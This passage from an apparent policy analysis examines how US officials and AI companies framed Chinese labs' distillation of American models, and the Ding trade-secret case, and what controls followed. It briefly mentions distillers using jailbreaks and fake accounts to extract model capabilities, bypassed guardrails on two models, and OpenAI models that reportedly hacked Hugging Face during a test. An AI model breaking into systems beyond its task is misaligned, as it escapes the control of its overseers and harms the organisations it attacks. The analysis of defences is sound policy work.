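The distillation accusations also didn't grow steadily more severe. Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security policy (not Chhabria, the judge in Ding's case), spoke of stolen trade secrets in Senate testimony (Chhabra, 2025). Two months later, Anthropic published its evidence and made a narrower accusation, that its terms and regional restrictions had been violated. According to the Taipei Times (2026), OpenAI complained of free-riding in a memo that same month.

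In April, Mahmood and Toner testified to Congress six days apart and described the same accusations in very different ways. Mahmood (2026) did so in *China’s Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology*.

The government also adopted some of the companies' vocabulary. Anthropic wrote of "industrial-scale campaigns" in February, the White House used the phrase in an April memo, and the NSA, CISA and FBI put it in the title of their September advisory. Intelligence Community News' *NSA, FBI, and CISA warn of China-based AI distillation campaigns* reproduces the NSA's summary. Michael Kratsios, who wrote the April memo, was blunter in an X post quoted by MeriTalk. The State Department then raised the subject with other governments in a cable quoted in TechRadar's *Extraction and distillation*.

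| Date | Speaker | Words | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | Lisa Monaco, deputy attorney general, on Ding | Companies "seeking an edge in the AI technology race" | U.S. Department of Justice |
| March 2025 | OpenAI, in policy proposals to the White House | American-led AI should "prevail over CCP-built autocratic, authoritarian AI" | OpenAI |
| December 2025 | Tarun Chhabra of Anthropic, to a Senate committee | "extracting intellectual property and trade secrets from America's leading companies" | Chhabra |
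| January 2026 | Roman Rozhavsky of the FBI, on Ding | "betrayed both the U.S. and his employer" | US Department of Justice |
| February 2026 | Google, on Ding | "stealing trade secrets has serious consequences" | Axios |
| February 2026 | OpenAI, to a House committee | "ongoing efforts to free-ride" | Taipei Times |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | "in violation of our terms of service and regional access restrictions" | Anthropic |
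| 16 April 2026 | Yusuf Mahmood, to a House committee | "an illicit, state-backed campaign to extract and steal American AI technology" | Mahmood |
| 22 April 2026 | Helen Toner, to a Senate committee | "a contractual violation" | Toner |
| 23 April 2026 | White House memo | "exploiting American expertise and innovation" | AP |
| April 2026 | Michael Kratsios, on X | "campaigns to steal American AI" | MeriTalk |
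| April 2026 | Bill Huizenga, sponsor of a House bill | "the latest frontier of Chinese economic coercion" | AP |
| Spring 2026 | State Department cable | "adversaries' extraction and distillation of U.S. A.I. models" | TechRadar |
| September 2026 | NSA | "U.S.-China competition in the frontier AI race" | Intelligence Community News |

Toner and Mahmood both specialise in AI policy and national security, and they drew on the same public accusations, so the facts alone don't require the stronger description. Toner was reporting how the companies classified the conduct, while Mahmood was making a case about what China is doing.

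### What changes along the way

Often the accused changes from foreign entities or companies to China itself. The April memo blamed foreign entities "principally based in China". ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in ‘Industrial-Scale Campaign’* blames China, and quotes the memo's plural "campaigns" as a single campaign. The Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026) also described foreigners "cracking into" American networks, though distillers gain access through accounts. The September advisory named six companies, but Defense One's headline was *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026).

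Part of the reason is that headlines use "China" as shorthand for Chinese companies. This misleads nobody when the headline is that China leads in solar panels. But when a leak is reported, whether the state was involved is still an open question, and the shorthand implies that it was, even if the writer didn't intend that.

Mahmood deliberately links the person to the country. He cites Article 7 of China's National Intelligence Law, which requires citizens to cooperate with intelligence work, and adds that about 38% of the top AI researchers at American labs and institutions earned their undergraduate degrees in China. The law gives labs a fair reason to consider who can open which files. But it isn't evidence that the state used any particular person, and the argument would apply equally to a Chinese engineer who had taken nothing.

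Mahmood also told the committee that Ding's thefts were "sparked by an encounter with Chinese intelligence officers". The Justice Department announcement he cites for this doesn't mention intelligence officers. Judge Chhabria later wrote that nothing at trial had tied Ding's colleagues in China to the government. Mahmood spoke four months before the acquittal, so he could fairly rely on the espionage verdicts, but those verdicts didn't include a finding that Ding had met intelligence officers.

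Accounts of distillation can move very quickly from commercial gain to state benefit. In the NSA's summary, progress in Chinese AI models "enhances its military and cyberattack capabilities". "Its" must mean China's, although the sentence has mentioned only models. Similarly, the agencies had called distillation the core of the companies' own development strategy, but CyberScoop opened its article by calling it a critical part of "China's AI industrial policy".

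*OpenAI Alleges China's DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026), a brief from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington think tank, notes that the Chinese army uses DeepSeek to streamline its health system. There is a real argument here, since better civilian models will help an army that uses them. But that would also be true of a model built without copying anyone. Blaming the military benefit on distillation would require knowing how much of the model's quality came from distillation, and nobody has measured that.

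Separate incidents are also described as a single campaign. The word fits the larger distillation efforts, each of which used hundreds or thousands of coordinated accounts. Mahmood goes further and treats Ding and the labs as part of one state-backed effort, although Ding worked largely on his own and the labs compete with one another. He argues in part that Chinese models have trailed American ones by a steady few months, which independent innovation would be unlikely to produce. But a developer that read the published research and hired well might also trail by a few months, and SCSP's chart suggests that the lead hasn't been very steady.

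The last change is to describe the theft as part of a race between the US and China. Google's loss can be described without saying who is ahead in AI. Once the theft is part of a race, though, any gain for China counts as an American loss, so nobody has to show that the stolen material was useful. *The US Must Win the AI Race*, from the House Select Committee on the CCP, goes furthest, declaring a "new Cold War" with AI at its centre.

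Descriptions can also shift back from an attack by a rival state to a theft. After the August acquittal, The Next Web called what remained "a theft case, serious but ordinary". When the US government imposed sanctions in October, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft* (Hess, 2026) described the theft as "apparently to benefit Chinese firms".

### Who has to be convinced

The four questions from the theory of securitization bring out the difference between the cases:

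| | Ding | Distillation |
|---|---|---|
| Who makes the claim? | Prosecutors and the FBI | The companies that own the models, then the White House, Congress and the agencies |
| What do they say is under threat? | Google's secrets in the theft counts, American technological leadership in the public statements | The companies' investment, the American lead in AI, and safety from misuse |
| Who must be persuaded? | A jury, then a judge | Legislators, officials and foreign governments |
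| What do they ask for? | Prison | Shared intelligence, tighter chip controls and penalties for the labs |

The third row matters most. Ding's prosecutors had to prove the link to the Chinese state in court, and a judge eventually rejected it. The agencies' statement that the distillation happened "likely with Chinese government awareness" has not been tested that way. The Next Web warned against treating awareness as evidence that the government directed the distillation, but legislators and reporters can make that claim without being cross-examined.

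Whether this counts as securitization depends on how strictly one reads Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde. Officials have presented the leaks as threats to the state, and Anthropic added the urgency that usually goes with such a claim, writing that "the window to act is narrow". Their audience has largely accepted this framing. AP reported that the House Foreign Affairs Committee backed Huizenga's bill unanimously, which suggests that both parties accepted the security argument. But most of the response has gone through ordinary channels, and little of it is what Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde would call emergency measures.

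### The same taking between American companies

If the foreign link explains the language, similar thefts within the United States should be described differently. The best comparison is the case of Anthony Levandowski, an engineer on Google's self-driving car project, which is now the separate company Waymo. He downloaded thousands of files shortly before he left, and Uber then bought the company he founded. Prosecutors charged him in the same federal court as Ding, under the same theft statute, with Google again as the victim. The details about Levandowski below come from the Justice Department's announcements and press coverage of the case between 2017 and 2021.

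| | Levandowski | Ding |
|---|---|---|
| Material taken | About 14,000 files on self-driving cars | 1,255 documents on AI chips and data centres |
| New business | Otto, which Uber bought in 2016 | Zhisuan, in Shanghai |
| First charges | 33 counts of theft or attempted theft | 4 counts of theft |
| Final charges | The same | 7 counts of theft and 7 of economic espionage |
| Convictions | 1 count of theft, after a guilty plea | 7 counts of theft, after a trial |
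| Prison sentence | 18 months | One day less than a year |
| Restitution | About $756,000 | Nearly $190,000 |
| What followed | A presidential pardon in January 2021, before he served any time | Appeals by both sides, and sanctions on Zhisuan and one of its backers |

The sentencing judge, William Alsup, called Levandowski's theft "the biggest trade secret crime I have ever seen". The US Attorney in San Francisco, David Anderson, treated it as a matter of changing jobs honestly, saying that people may leave a company but may not fill their pockets on the way out. When the country's interests did come up, they counted in Levandowski's favour. The White House justified his pardon partly by quoting Alsup's description of him as a "brilliant, groundbreaking engineer that our country needs".

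So the foreign link did not get Ding a longer sentence, but it exposed him to the espionage charges, each carrying up to 15 years, and brought the Justice Department's counterintelligence section into the case. Sanctions were possible only because Zhisuan and its backers were foreign, as the sanctions law requires. Prosecutors never charged Uber, which settled Waymo's lawsuit for shares then worth about $245 million.

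That settlement is also a good reason to treat the cases differently. Waymo could sue Uber in San Francisco and expect to collect. Google would have had far more trouble recovering money or files from a start-up in Shanghai, and Ding had a one-way ticket to Beijing. Even a government that didn't believe it was in an AI race with China could reasonably respond more forcefully when stolen files were about to leave its jurisdiction.

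The two cases differ in other ways too. Levandowski pleaded guilty, while Ding went to trial. Levandowski's files were about cars, and prosecutors charged him in 2019, before ChatGPT made AI a major political topic. Two cases are too few to separate the effects of these differences from the effect of China.

Comparing different stages of Ding's case avoids several of the differences that complicate comparisons between separate cases. Monaco spoke of a race in 2024, when Ding was charged only with theft. It seems she could use that language because the secrets were going to China, although that alone doesn't make a theft espionage.

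In a 2021 study for the Committee of 100, an organisation of prominent Chinese Americans, the law professor Andrew Kim examined prosecutions under the Economic Espionage Act from 1996 to 2020. The Justice Department issued press releases in about four-fifths of the cases against people with Asian names and about half of those against people with Western names. Kim classified defendants by name, so the difference could reflect alleged links to China, ethnic prejudice, or both. It suggests that the public hears about an unrepresentative set of thefts.

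The AI companies' disputes with each other have stayed commercial. Elon Musk's xAI sued a former engineer, Xuechen Li, in August 2025, alleging that he had copied confidential files before taking a job at OpenAI. A month later it sued OpenAI, accusing it of hiring xAI staff to get xAI's secrets. OpenAI called this harassment by Musk. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the first version of the complaint against OpenAI in February 2026 because xAI had said too little about what OpenAI itself had done wrong, but she let xAI try again. xAI brought these civil suits to get its secrets back, and the absence of prosecutors explains some of the difference in tone.

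The closest domestic parallel to the distillation accusations involves the two main accusers, Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude in August 2025, *Wired* reported in *Anthropic Revokes OpenAI's Access to Claude*. OpenAI's staff had been using Claude's coding tools before the launch of GPT-5, which Anthropic called "a direct violation of our terms of service". OpenAI replied that testing competitors' models is standard in the industry.

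Anthropic described OpenAI's conduct only as a breach. Six months later it called the Chinese labs' conduct a breach, an attack and a national security risk. The two cases did differ. OpenAI had an account in its own name, nobody reported millions of exchanges, and Anthropic said it would keep access open for safety testing. Fake accounts and hidden reasoning would justify stronger words against any company, but they don't explain the references to authoritarian governments, which depend on where the labs are.

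### Who gains from the stronger description

Anthropic most obviously benefits when distillation is described as an attack by a rival state. Its February announcement went straight from the accusations to its support for export controls on chips. People had been taking the Chinese labs' rapid progress as a sign that the controls were failing, but Anthropic argued that the progress relied on American models. Chinese labs also sell cheaper competitors to Claude or give them away, so any measure that slows them helps Anthropic's business.

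A year earlier, in its March 2025 proposals, OpenAI had contrasted American AI with the Chinese Communist Party's and asked the government for policies that would help American developers. Prosecutors and the FBI could announce a first conviction of its kind. Mahmood recommended new AI offices in government, drawing on a report he had co-written. FDD wanted more staff and steadier funding for the government's standards institute, a modest request for a brief about "industrial espionage".

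Toner warned the Senate that companies could use the fear of theft as an excuse to tell the government and the public less about the dangers of their own models. She pointed out that most of what outsiders need to know, such as safety test results, overlaps little with the secrets a competitor would want.

A company with a stake in an accusation can still be right. Most thefts come to light because the victim complains, and only a model's owner has the logs that could reveal distillation. Anthropic may also care about more than sales. When it stopped serving Chinese-owned companies in September 2025, an executive told the *Financial Times* that the decision would cost it revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars.

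Anthropic's counts of accounts and exchanges are specific, and a court or an auditor could check them against the logs. Its inference that Chinese progress depends "in significant part" on American models is much harder to check, but that inference is what supports the company's policy. It also allows either outcome to count in the policy's favor. If Chinese models fall behind, that can be taken as a sign that the controls are working, and if they catch up, that can be taken as evidence of distillation and a reason to tighten the controls. Anthropic could fix this by publishing its research on how much distillation adds to a model.

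Its argument that distillation at scale requires advanced chips is only half convincing, because training on the outputs takes chips but collecting the outputs takes very few.

### Didn't the American labs do the same?

Many people's first reaction to Anthropic's accusations was to laugh. *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off* (Lichtenberg, 2026) quotes a Reddit user who wrote "How the turn tables". Five months earlier, Anthropic had agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion, about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books, over copies it had downloaded from pirate libraries. American AI companies have trained on other people's writing without asking, and have defended this in court as fair use, the copyright rule that permits some copying without permission. CyberScoop likewise noted that the companies the September advisory protects face lawsuits from artists, authors and media organisations.

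The objection is to the moral language, particularly the use of "theft" for learning from text someone else produced. It has no bearing on whether the Chinese labs distilled Claude, and if Anthropic wronged authors, that doesn't entitle DeepSeek to open fake accounts.

One answer is that the courts have treated training on material separately from how it was obtained. In the authors' case against Anthropic, Alsup, who had also sentenced Levandowski, ruled in June 2025 that training on books was fair use but that building a library of pirated copies was not. The settlement was about the pirated copies. This distinction is of limited help to Anthropic because it also helps the distillers. By the same reasoning, training on Claude's answers could be acceptable, and the wrong would be that the labs got them through disguised accounts and despite a ban.

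A second answer is that a distilled model competes directly with its teacher, whereas a chatbot doesn't replace a novel. Authors and news organisations argue that chatbots do compete with their work, and Judge Chhabria gave them some support two days after Alsup's ruling. He ruled for Meta in a similar lawsuit because the authors suing had argued it badly, but wrote that training on copyrighted work without permission would be unlawful in many circumstances, since a model can flood the market with competing works.

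Terms of service are the most awkward comparison for Anthropic. Reddit sued it in June 2025 for scraping users' posts, and alleged that Anthropic's bots had returned more than 100,000 times after Anthropic said it had blocked them from the site. The allegation is unproven, but it is very similar to Anthropic's own complaint. In both, a company says a competitor or customer kept taking text from its service after being told to stop.

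The remaining answer is that a capable model without safeguards might help someone attack a power grid, which a pirated novel can't do. That difference is real, but it applies to any unsafe model, including American ones. It is a reason to worry more about what a lab releases than about whose outputs it trained on.

AP adds that American companies also borrow from Chinese ones, citing Anysphere, which built a version of its Cursor coding tool on a Moonshot model. But Moonshot publishes its models' weights for others to use, which weakens the comparison. OpenAI is a stronger example because, in its March 2025 proposals, it asked the government to protect American developers' freedom to train on copyrighted material, and warned that the country could otherwise lose the AI race to China. A year after using the race to defend copying by American companies, OpenAI used it to condemn copying from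 them.

### Does talk of a race change minds?

Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who co-wrote the 2018 study of the race narrative, returned to the subject in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025). By then, prominent Americans were describing a race with China to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, which would give the winner a decisive advantage. Ó hÉigeartaigh found little evidence that China was running that race. The Chinese government was investing heavily in AI, but put more emphasis on using it throughout the economy. He worried that the story could become true if each side acted on it.

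Theft and distillation fit ordinary competition better than a national race to superintelligence, though they might look like evidence of one. Distillation is a cheap way to approach a model that already exists, but a lab that wanted to reach superintelligence first would still have to do research that nobody has done yet. Ding wanted to sell computing clusters. The cases therefore support the claim that Chinese companies are trying hard to catch up, but add very little to the claim that their government is racing for a decisive advantage. Ó hÉigeartaigh's evidence is from 2025, though, and Chinese policy could have changed since.

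One experiment on public opinion comes close to this question. Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe surveyed 2,000 American adults in 2018 for *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends* (2019). All participants read that the United States and China might be starting an AI arms race. Some also read a nationalist message about staying ahead, others about the risks of such a race, and others an appeal to common humanity. All participants then rated how much they agreed that the United States should invest more in military AI, and that it should work hard to cooperate with China.

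The nationalist message barely changed people's answers. Only the message about risks had a clear effect, and it made people less keen on military investment. People were also quite willing to support both investment and cooperation.

This is mildly reassuring about race rhetoric, but the experiment didn't test how people react to a theft. It didn't mention stolen technology or export controls, and it came years before most Americans had used a chatbot. A theft also gives people a grievance, which could move them more than a warning that a rival is investing. A better test would describe the same copying to everyone and vary only whether the culprit was American or Chinese and whether officials called it a breach or an attack. It would then ask separately about chip controls and the speed of AI development.

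The last distinction matters because people can accept that there is an AI race without wanting to rush development. In a 2025 Gallup poll for SCSP, about four in five Americans said it was important for the US to have more advanced AI than other countries. About as many wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that meant developing AI more slowly.

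## Which controls followed, and have they worked?

The US government has responded to distillation mostly with warnings, shared information and a bill that Congress hasn't passed. It has done more to restrict Chinese companies' access to chips, but officials have mainly given other reasons for that. The defences American AI companies built into their products have probably reduced distillation more than any government measure. It is harder to tell whether they have slowed a Chinese lab, because the evidence comes from a few anonymous sources.

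### The White House memorandum

Michael Kratsios sent memorandum NSTM-4 to the heads of federal departments and agencies on 23 April 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum*. He described distillation campaigns that used proxy accounts and jailbreaks to extract the capabilities of American models. Bloomberg's *US Seeks to Halt US AI Model ‘Exploitation’ by Chinese Rivals* (2026) called the memo the first major American response to the companies' complaints.

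The memo didn't need a vote in Congress, but it imposes no penalties. According to Just Security, the administration promised to tell American AI companies what it learns about distillers and their tactics, help them coordinate their defences, and develop best practices with them. It also promised to "explore a range of measures" to hold the foreign actors accountable. The next day, the State Department reportedly told its diplomats to warn other governments about DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, and sent a formal message to Beijing.

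The promise of accountability was vague, perhaps because President Trump planned to meet Xi Jinping three weeks later, as The Next Web noted. In a memo called *AI Distillation Attacks*, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, objected that the White House had not specified which legal powers it would use or given a plan for enforcement. But the institute welcomed NSTM-4's treatment of ordinary distillation as legitimate. Some American companies sell distillation as a service, so a rule against the technique itself would hurt them too.

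GovExec reports that a presidential memorandum in June directed the defence secretary, the head of the NSA and others to work with companies on protecting advanced models from theft and copying. The memorandum covered both distillation and the security of data centres.

### The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act

The main proposal in Congress is H.R. 8283, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), which Representatives Bill Huizenga and John Moolenaar introduced on 15 April. It defines a "model extraction attack" as extracting a closed-source model's capabilities without authorisation to replicate, develop, train or improve another AI model. The querying must also meet at least one of three conditions:

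1. It gets round identity checks or technical, contractual or geographic limits on access.
2. It uses fraudulent, misrepresented or unauthorised credentials.
3. It breaks terms that forbid using the model's outputs to build or improve another model.

Officials could infer the purpose of the queries from their volume and timing, coordination between accounts, or a focus on particular capabilities. Anthropic published such evidence about DeepSeek and MiniMax in February. An official could therefore identify an attacker without seeing its training data, which OpenAI could not do with DeepSeek in 2025.

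If the bill became law, the government would then act in stages:

- Within 180 days, the Commerce Department would identify foreign entities that had carried out such attacks, and businesses that sell them disguised access. The original text gave this job to the State Department, but the committee changed it, according to IAPS.
- The government would publish the names of recent attackers on an "AI Model Extraction Attackers List".
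- Within 210 days, the officials who decide on the Entity List would vote on whether to add attackers, the businesses that helped them, and affiliates linked by at least 50% ownership.
- The President could freeze their American assets and prohibit transactions with them, but would not have to.

As introduced, the bill limits the Entity List vote to attacks that happen after Commerce finishes its first assessment. If the department took the full 180 days, a vote on day 210 could cover at most 30 days of activity, and none of the campaigns that prompted the bill. The President's sanctions don't have this limit, and officials could also put the labs on the Entity List using their existing powers.

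The text names no company or incident, but it plainly grew out of the distillation accusations, since the "fraudulent account network providers" it describes are the proxy businesses Anthropic had written about two months earlier. The opening section also lists model weights and architectures among the things attackers acquire. Distillation provides neither, so the text the committee voted on described a worse loss than the companies had reported.

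The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill by 43 votes to 0 on 22 April, and Just Security said Congress might add it to the annual defence bill. It was still not law on 15 November, when Hansen urged Congress to pass it in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (2026). In October, members of both parties had proposed a more modest bill, under which NIST, the federal standards institute, would help develop guidance for companies (CyberScoop, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*, 2026). One sponsor argued that staying ahead is "incredibly expensive" for American companies and that distillation rewards stealing over innovation.

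### The Entity List

People who want a quick way to penalise a Chinese lab often suggest adding it to the Entity List. The list already exists, and American suppliers need a licence, which is hard to get, to sell to a company on it.

In June 2026, Reuters reported that a committee of officials from several departments had voted in 2025 to blacklist DeepSeek, the memory-chip maker CXMT and more than 100 other companies, but that the Trump administration had held off. The administration feared raising tensions with Beijing, according to Stan (2026), in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*.

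The reported case against DeepSeek didn't rest on distillation. Officials had publicly accused the company of supporting China's military and intelligence operations, and the committee voted before OpenAI and Anthropic made their 2026 accusations. Distillation may still have played some part in the vote, since OpenAI first complained about DeepSeek in January 2025.

Two unnamed sources described the delay, but it is easy to check that, by June, Commerce had added nothing to the Entity List since October 2025. Philip Luck of the Center for Strategic and International Studies called that the longest gap in more than ten years, according to *美国政府暂缓拉黑DeepSeek、长鑫存储等百余家中企* (齐, 2026), a Chinese retelling of the Reuters report. One source said that Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary responsible for the list, had been trying to avoid listing Chinese companies since late 2025. His bureau said only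 that it routinely uses the Entity List among other tools.

The toughest thing H.R. 8283 would require is a vote on the Entity List. That may not lead to action, since officials had already held such a vote on DeepSeek and Commerce hadn't acted on it.

Commerce added seven companies in Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand to its Entity List in November. The best known is Megaspeed, which is based in Singapore. The department did not say that any of the seven had diverted advanced computing hardware to unauthorised users, but it cited a "significant risk" that they would, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026).

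One of the seven, Apex, is Alibaba's Singapore unit. Alibaba says that Apex "never diverted" restricted chips and that it will fight the listing (Stanciuc, 2026, *US blacklists Alibaba’s Singapore unit Apex over its Megaspeed ties*). Separately, Anthropic accuses Alibaba of the largest distillation campaign so far, but the stated reason for the listing concerns only chips.

### Computing power overseas

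The Commerce Department has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but Chinese companies could still rent the same chips in data centres elsewhere in Asia. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 limits their access to large amounts of this computing power by requiring licences, according to *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), a Reuters report in The Business Times.

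People worried about distillation had asked for a rule like this. IAPS argued in the spring that rented chips could help a lab use distilled data and would free its chips in China for other work. In July the White House accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable 5, according to CyberScoop's *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable* (2026). The rule followed four months later.

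The rule is reportedly meant to close a loophole that allows the use of Nvidia processors without importing them. That loophole would have existed even if no Chinese company had ever distilled an American model. The Moonshot affair came first, and may have made the rule easier to defend or affected its timing.

### The June controls on Anthropic's models

Two days after Anthropic wrote to the Senate about Alibaba's distillation, the US government restricted Anthropic's newest models. From the dates alone, a reader might conclude that officials wanted to keep the models away from distillers.

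Commerce required export licences for the Mythos and Fable models after researchers found ways round their safety guardrails, according to Mills (2026) in *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026*. Mills calls this the first use of export controls directly on a model's weights and attributes no part of the decision to distillation, though a short news article is weak evidence of what Commerce had in mind. The two problems overlap a little, since distillers also use jailbreaks, but guardrails that fail are a danger even if nobody trains another model on the outputs.

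### What did the incidents cause?

A useful test is whether the government would probably have taken the same step if the incident had never happened.

| Measure | Status | Stated or reported reason | Part played by theft or distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export controls on AI chips | In force since October 2022 | China's military and technological development | None at the start, but supporters now cite distillation in their defence |
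| Entity List additions, including DeepSeek | Approved in 2025 and not carried out by June 2026 | For DeepSeek, support for the military and intelligence services | Unknown, probably small |
| NSTM-4 | Issued in April 2026 | Distillation campaigns | Caused it |
| H.R. 8283 | Through committee, but not law by mid-November 2026 | Model extraction, with no incident named | Caused it |
| Controls on Anthropic's models | Imposed in June 2026, and Fable 5 was back on sale on 1 July | Guardrails that people could bypass | None reported |
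| Presidential memo on model security | Issued in June 2026 | Theft, copying and attacks on data centres | Helped to justify it |
| Sanctions on five entities linked to Ding | Imposed in October 2026 | Theft of Google's trade secrets | Caused them |
| Rule on overseas computing power | In force since 19 November 2026 | Chinese companies' use of chips they can't import | Perhaps helped to justify it |
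| Listing of Megaspeed and six others | November 2026 | Risk of chip diversion | None stated |

The sanctions are the only measure in the table that both followed from an incident and imposed a burden on anyone. They punished a start-up and its backers for a conventional theft of files. No Chinese lab had faced a comparable penalty for distillation.

The chip controls are the clearest example of an incident supporting a policy that already existed. Officials adopted them before Google discovered Ding's copying and before R1 existed. Anthropic claims, as AI News also reported, that distillation makes the controls look less effective than they are, which is an argument for keeping them.

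Hansen's article links policies and incidents even more loosely. It opens with OpenAI models that hacked the company Hugging Face during a test in July. It then recommends the distillation bill and Entity List sanctions as a first step towards keeping AI under control, though neither would have affected that test.

### Proposals for going further

Just Security argues that distillation brings Chinese labs large benefits with little downside, and that only the government can change this. It proposes starting with the Entity List and escalating, if necessary, to sanctions that block a lab's dealings with Americans. It recommends making the sanctions optional so that a President can offer to delay them for a lab that stops distilling. The reasoning is sound, but the threat has to be believable, and by June the administration had already spent months avoiding a much milder step against DeepSeek.

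IAPS wants the Commerce Department to consider whether chips could support distillation whenever it makes decisions about exporting them. It would also bar federal agencies from using models made by companies responsible for distillation, with exemptions for national security and research. The reports required by H.R. 8283 would appear at least once a year for five years, instead of once a year for three.

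IAPS's boldest amendment would treat companies identified under the bill as having engaged in activity connected to "the significant theft of trade secrets". This would help the government use against them the 2022 law that it later used in Ding's case. American courts haven't settled whether answers sold to the public can contain a trade secret, and the amendment would sidestep that question. If an official found that a lab had broken terms of service, the lab could then fall into the same legal category as someone who copies secret files.

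A more modest proposal is to clarify what antitrust law lets AI companies tell each other about distillation. A distiller blocked by one company can move to another, so the companies would benefit from warning each other. They already have a forum for this, but Just Security cites a Bloomberg report that they were sharing little about distillation because they were unsure what the law allows. Just Security suggests that the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission issue a statement like their 2014 one on sharing cybersecurity information, and that Congress later write the protection into law. IAPS would have officials examine the legal barriers first. Either approach would address a known weakness, and officials would not first have to establish how much distillation helps China.

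### The objections

Critics of H.R. 8283 worry most about its definition. *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news article, cites unnamed experts who complain that the bill relies too heavily on breaches of terms of service. These private contracts vary between companies and change often, so a company could in effect change who is liable to federal sanctions by editing its terms. The article suggests requiring both deliberate account fraud and systematic extraction, and adding explicit protection for open-source development and safety research.

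The bill's text supports this. Any one of the three conditions is enough, and any foreign person who carries out an "attack" counts as an entity of concern, even in a friendly country. Suppose a university group in Germany uses an account in its own name to collect a few thousand answers from an American chatbot, then fine-tunes a small model on them. If the chatbot's terms forbid training other models on its answers, the group has met the definition. Commerce would be unlikely to put the group on a public list, but only the department's judgment would protect the researchers.

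The definition may also be too narrow. It refers to querying a model, but SenseTime allegedly bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude. A lab that got all its data this way might fall outside the definition even though it ended up with the same training material.

The Taiwanese report warns that the public list could depend on what AI companies disclose about their competitors, and calls for a public summary of the evidence behind each accusation. The errors in the September advisory's list of American models are a good reason to publish one. But the bill forbids the government to publish a company's confidential information in the list without that company's permission, so Anthropic or OpenAI could supply the evidence against a competitor and then keep it from the public.

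Even so, Just Security makes a good case for the assessment behind the list. It acknowledges that the public record doesn't yet show how central distillation is to any particular lab, and hopes the government's findings will. Officials could compare logs from several American companies, which no outsider can do now. But the logs contain little about what went into the Chinese models, which officials would also need to know.

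Another objection is that the grey market is too large to close. Programmers in China want Claude for ordinary work, so proxy businesses would have customers even if every lab stopped distilling. If the government sanctions a reseller, its owners can start again under another name, and it can't act against those outside China without help from other governments.

Capabilities also spread once a lab has distilled them. According to an analysis of the Chinese AI industry cited by Just Security, other developers pick them up from published techniques and open-weight models. Penalties aimed at named companies can't easily reach those developers.

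Tougher sanctions would also hurt American companies. Cloud providers would have to check their customers' identities more carefully, a burden industry groups have already complained about. Full blocking sanctions could disrupt payments and hosting and create legal trouble for American products built on Chinese open-weight models. Just Security calls these concerns legitimate and recommends exemptions and time to adjust, but argues that the security risk still justifies acting.

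### What the companies did themselves

Anthropic has reported a large drop in distillation without any of these sanctions. It wrote in *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (12 October 2026) that "early evidence suggests" its new methods have reduced the data that distillers harvest by about 90 to 99%.

To defend against distillation, Anthropic restricts access to Claude's reasoning, uses automatic classifiers to detect and block attempts to extract it, and makes repeated attempts more expensive. It has also banned tens of thousands of accounts, some less than two hours after they started, according to 许 in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*.

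Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that the number of "reasoning tokens extracted by distillers" is 10 to 100 times lower. The figure does not cover ordinary answers, which a distiller can still learn something from. Anthropic can also count only the extraction it detects, so the total would miss a campaign disguised as normal traffic.

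An experiment by Anthropic gives some idea of how much hiding a model's full reasoning limits distillation. 许 reports that a model distilled from full reasoning traces of Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, while one distilled from summarised traces scored 71.8%. Hiding the full reasoning therefore lowered the score by 8.6 points, a large drop, but the summaries were still good enough to train a capable coding model. Measuring the total gain from distillation would also require a score for the same model with no distilled data.

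The data that still gets out could be useful too. At 2,000 tokens per exchange, Alibaba's alleged campaign yielded about 302 billion tokens. If a campaign of that size now produced only 1 to 10% as much, it would collect:

302 billion × 1% ≈ 3 billion tokens

302 billion × 10% ≈ 30 billion tokens

DeepSeek fine-tuned R1 on 4.3 billion tokens. A 99% reduction would leave a campaign like Alibaba's with about 70% of that total, and a 90% reduction would leave it with about seven times that total. These estimates overstate what gets through because they count every token as reasoning. Still, it matters whether the reduction is closer to 90% or 99%, and Anthropic's range doesn't settle that.

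Some of the burden falls on legitimate users. To protect its models' reasoning, Anthropic stops new accounts from altering earlier parts of some conversations. Anthropic acknowledges on a help page that developers have legitimate reasons to do this, and some have had to change their software. On its newest models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, the restriction applies to every developer who uses the programming interface, including those with older accounts.

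The classifiers also raise false alarms, at a rate Anthropic puts below 0.1%. Since 24 September, Anthropic has charged for requests blocked by sufficiently accurate safeguards. If the rate applies to each request, a developer who sends a million legitimate requests could have up to a thousand blocked and still pay for them. Most developers would hardly notice, but it would annoy those whose work resembles extraction.

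According to 许, Anthropic says it has also turned away trillions of tokens' worth of paid traffic and lost "meaningful" revenue, and admits that doing nothing would have been easier. This makes its motives look somewhat better than if it had only asked for tighter export controls. The lost revenue also explains why Anthropic wants other developers to build similar defences, since distillers can otherwise switch to a model with weaker ones.

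### Have the Chinese labs slowed down?

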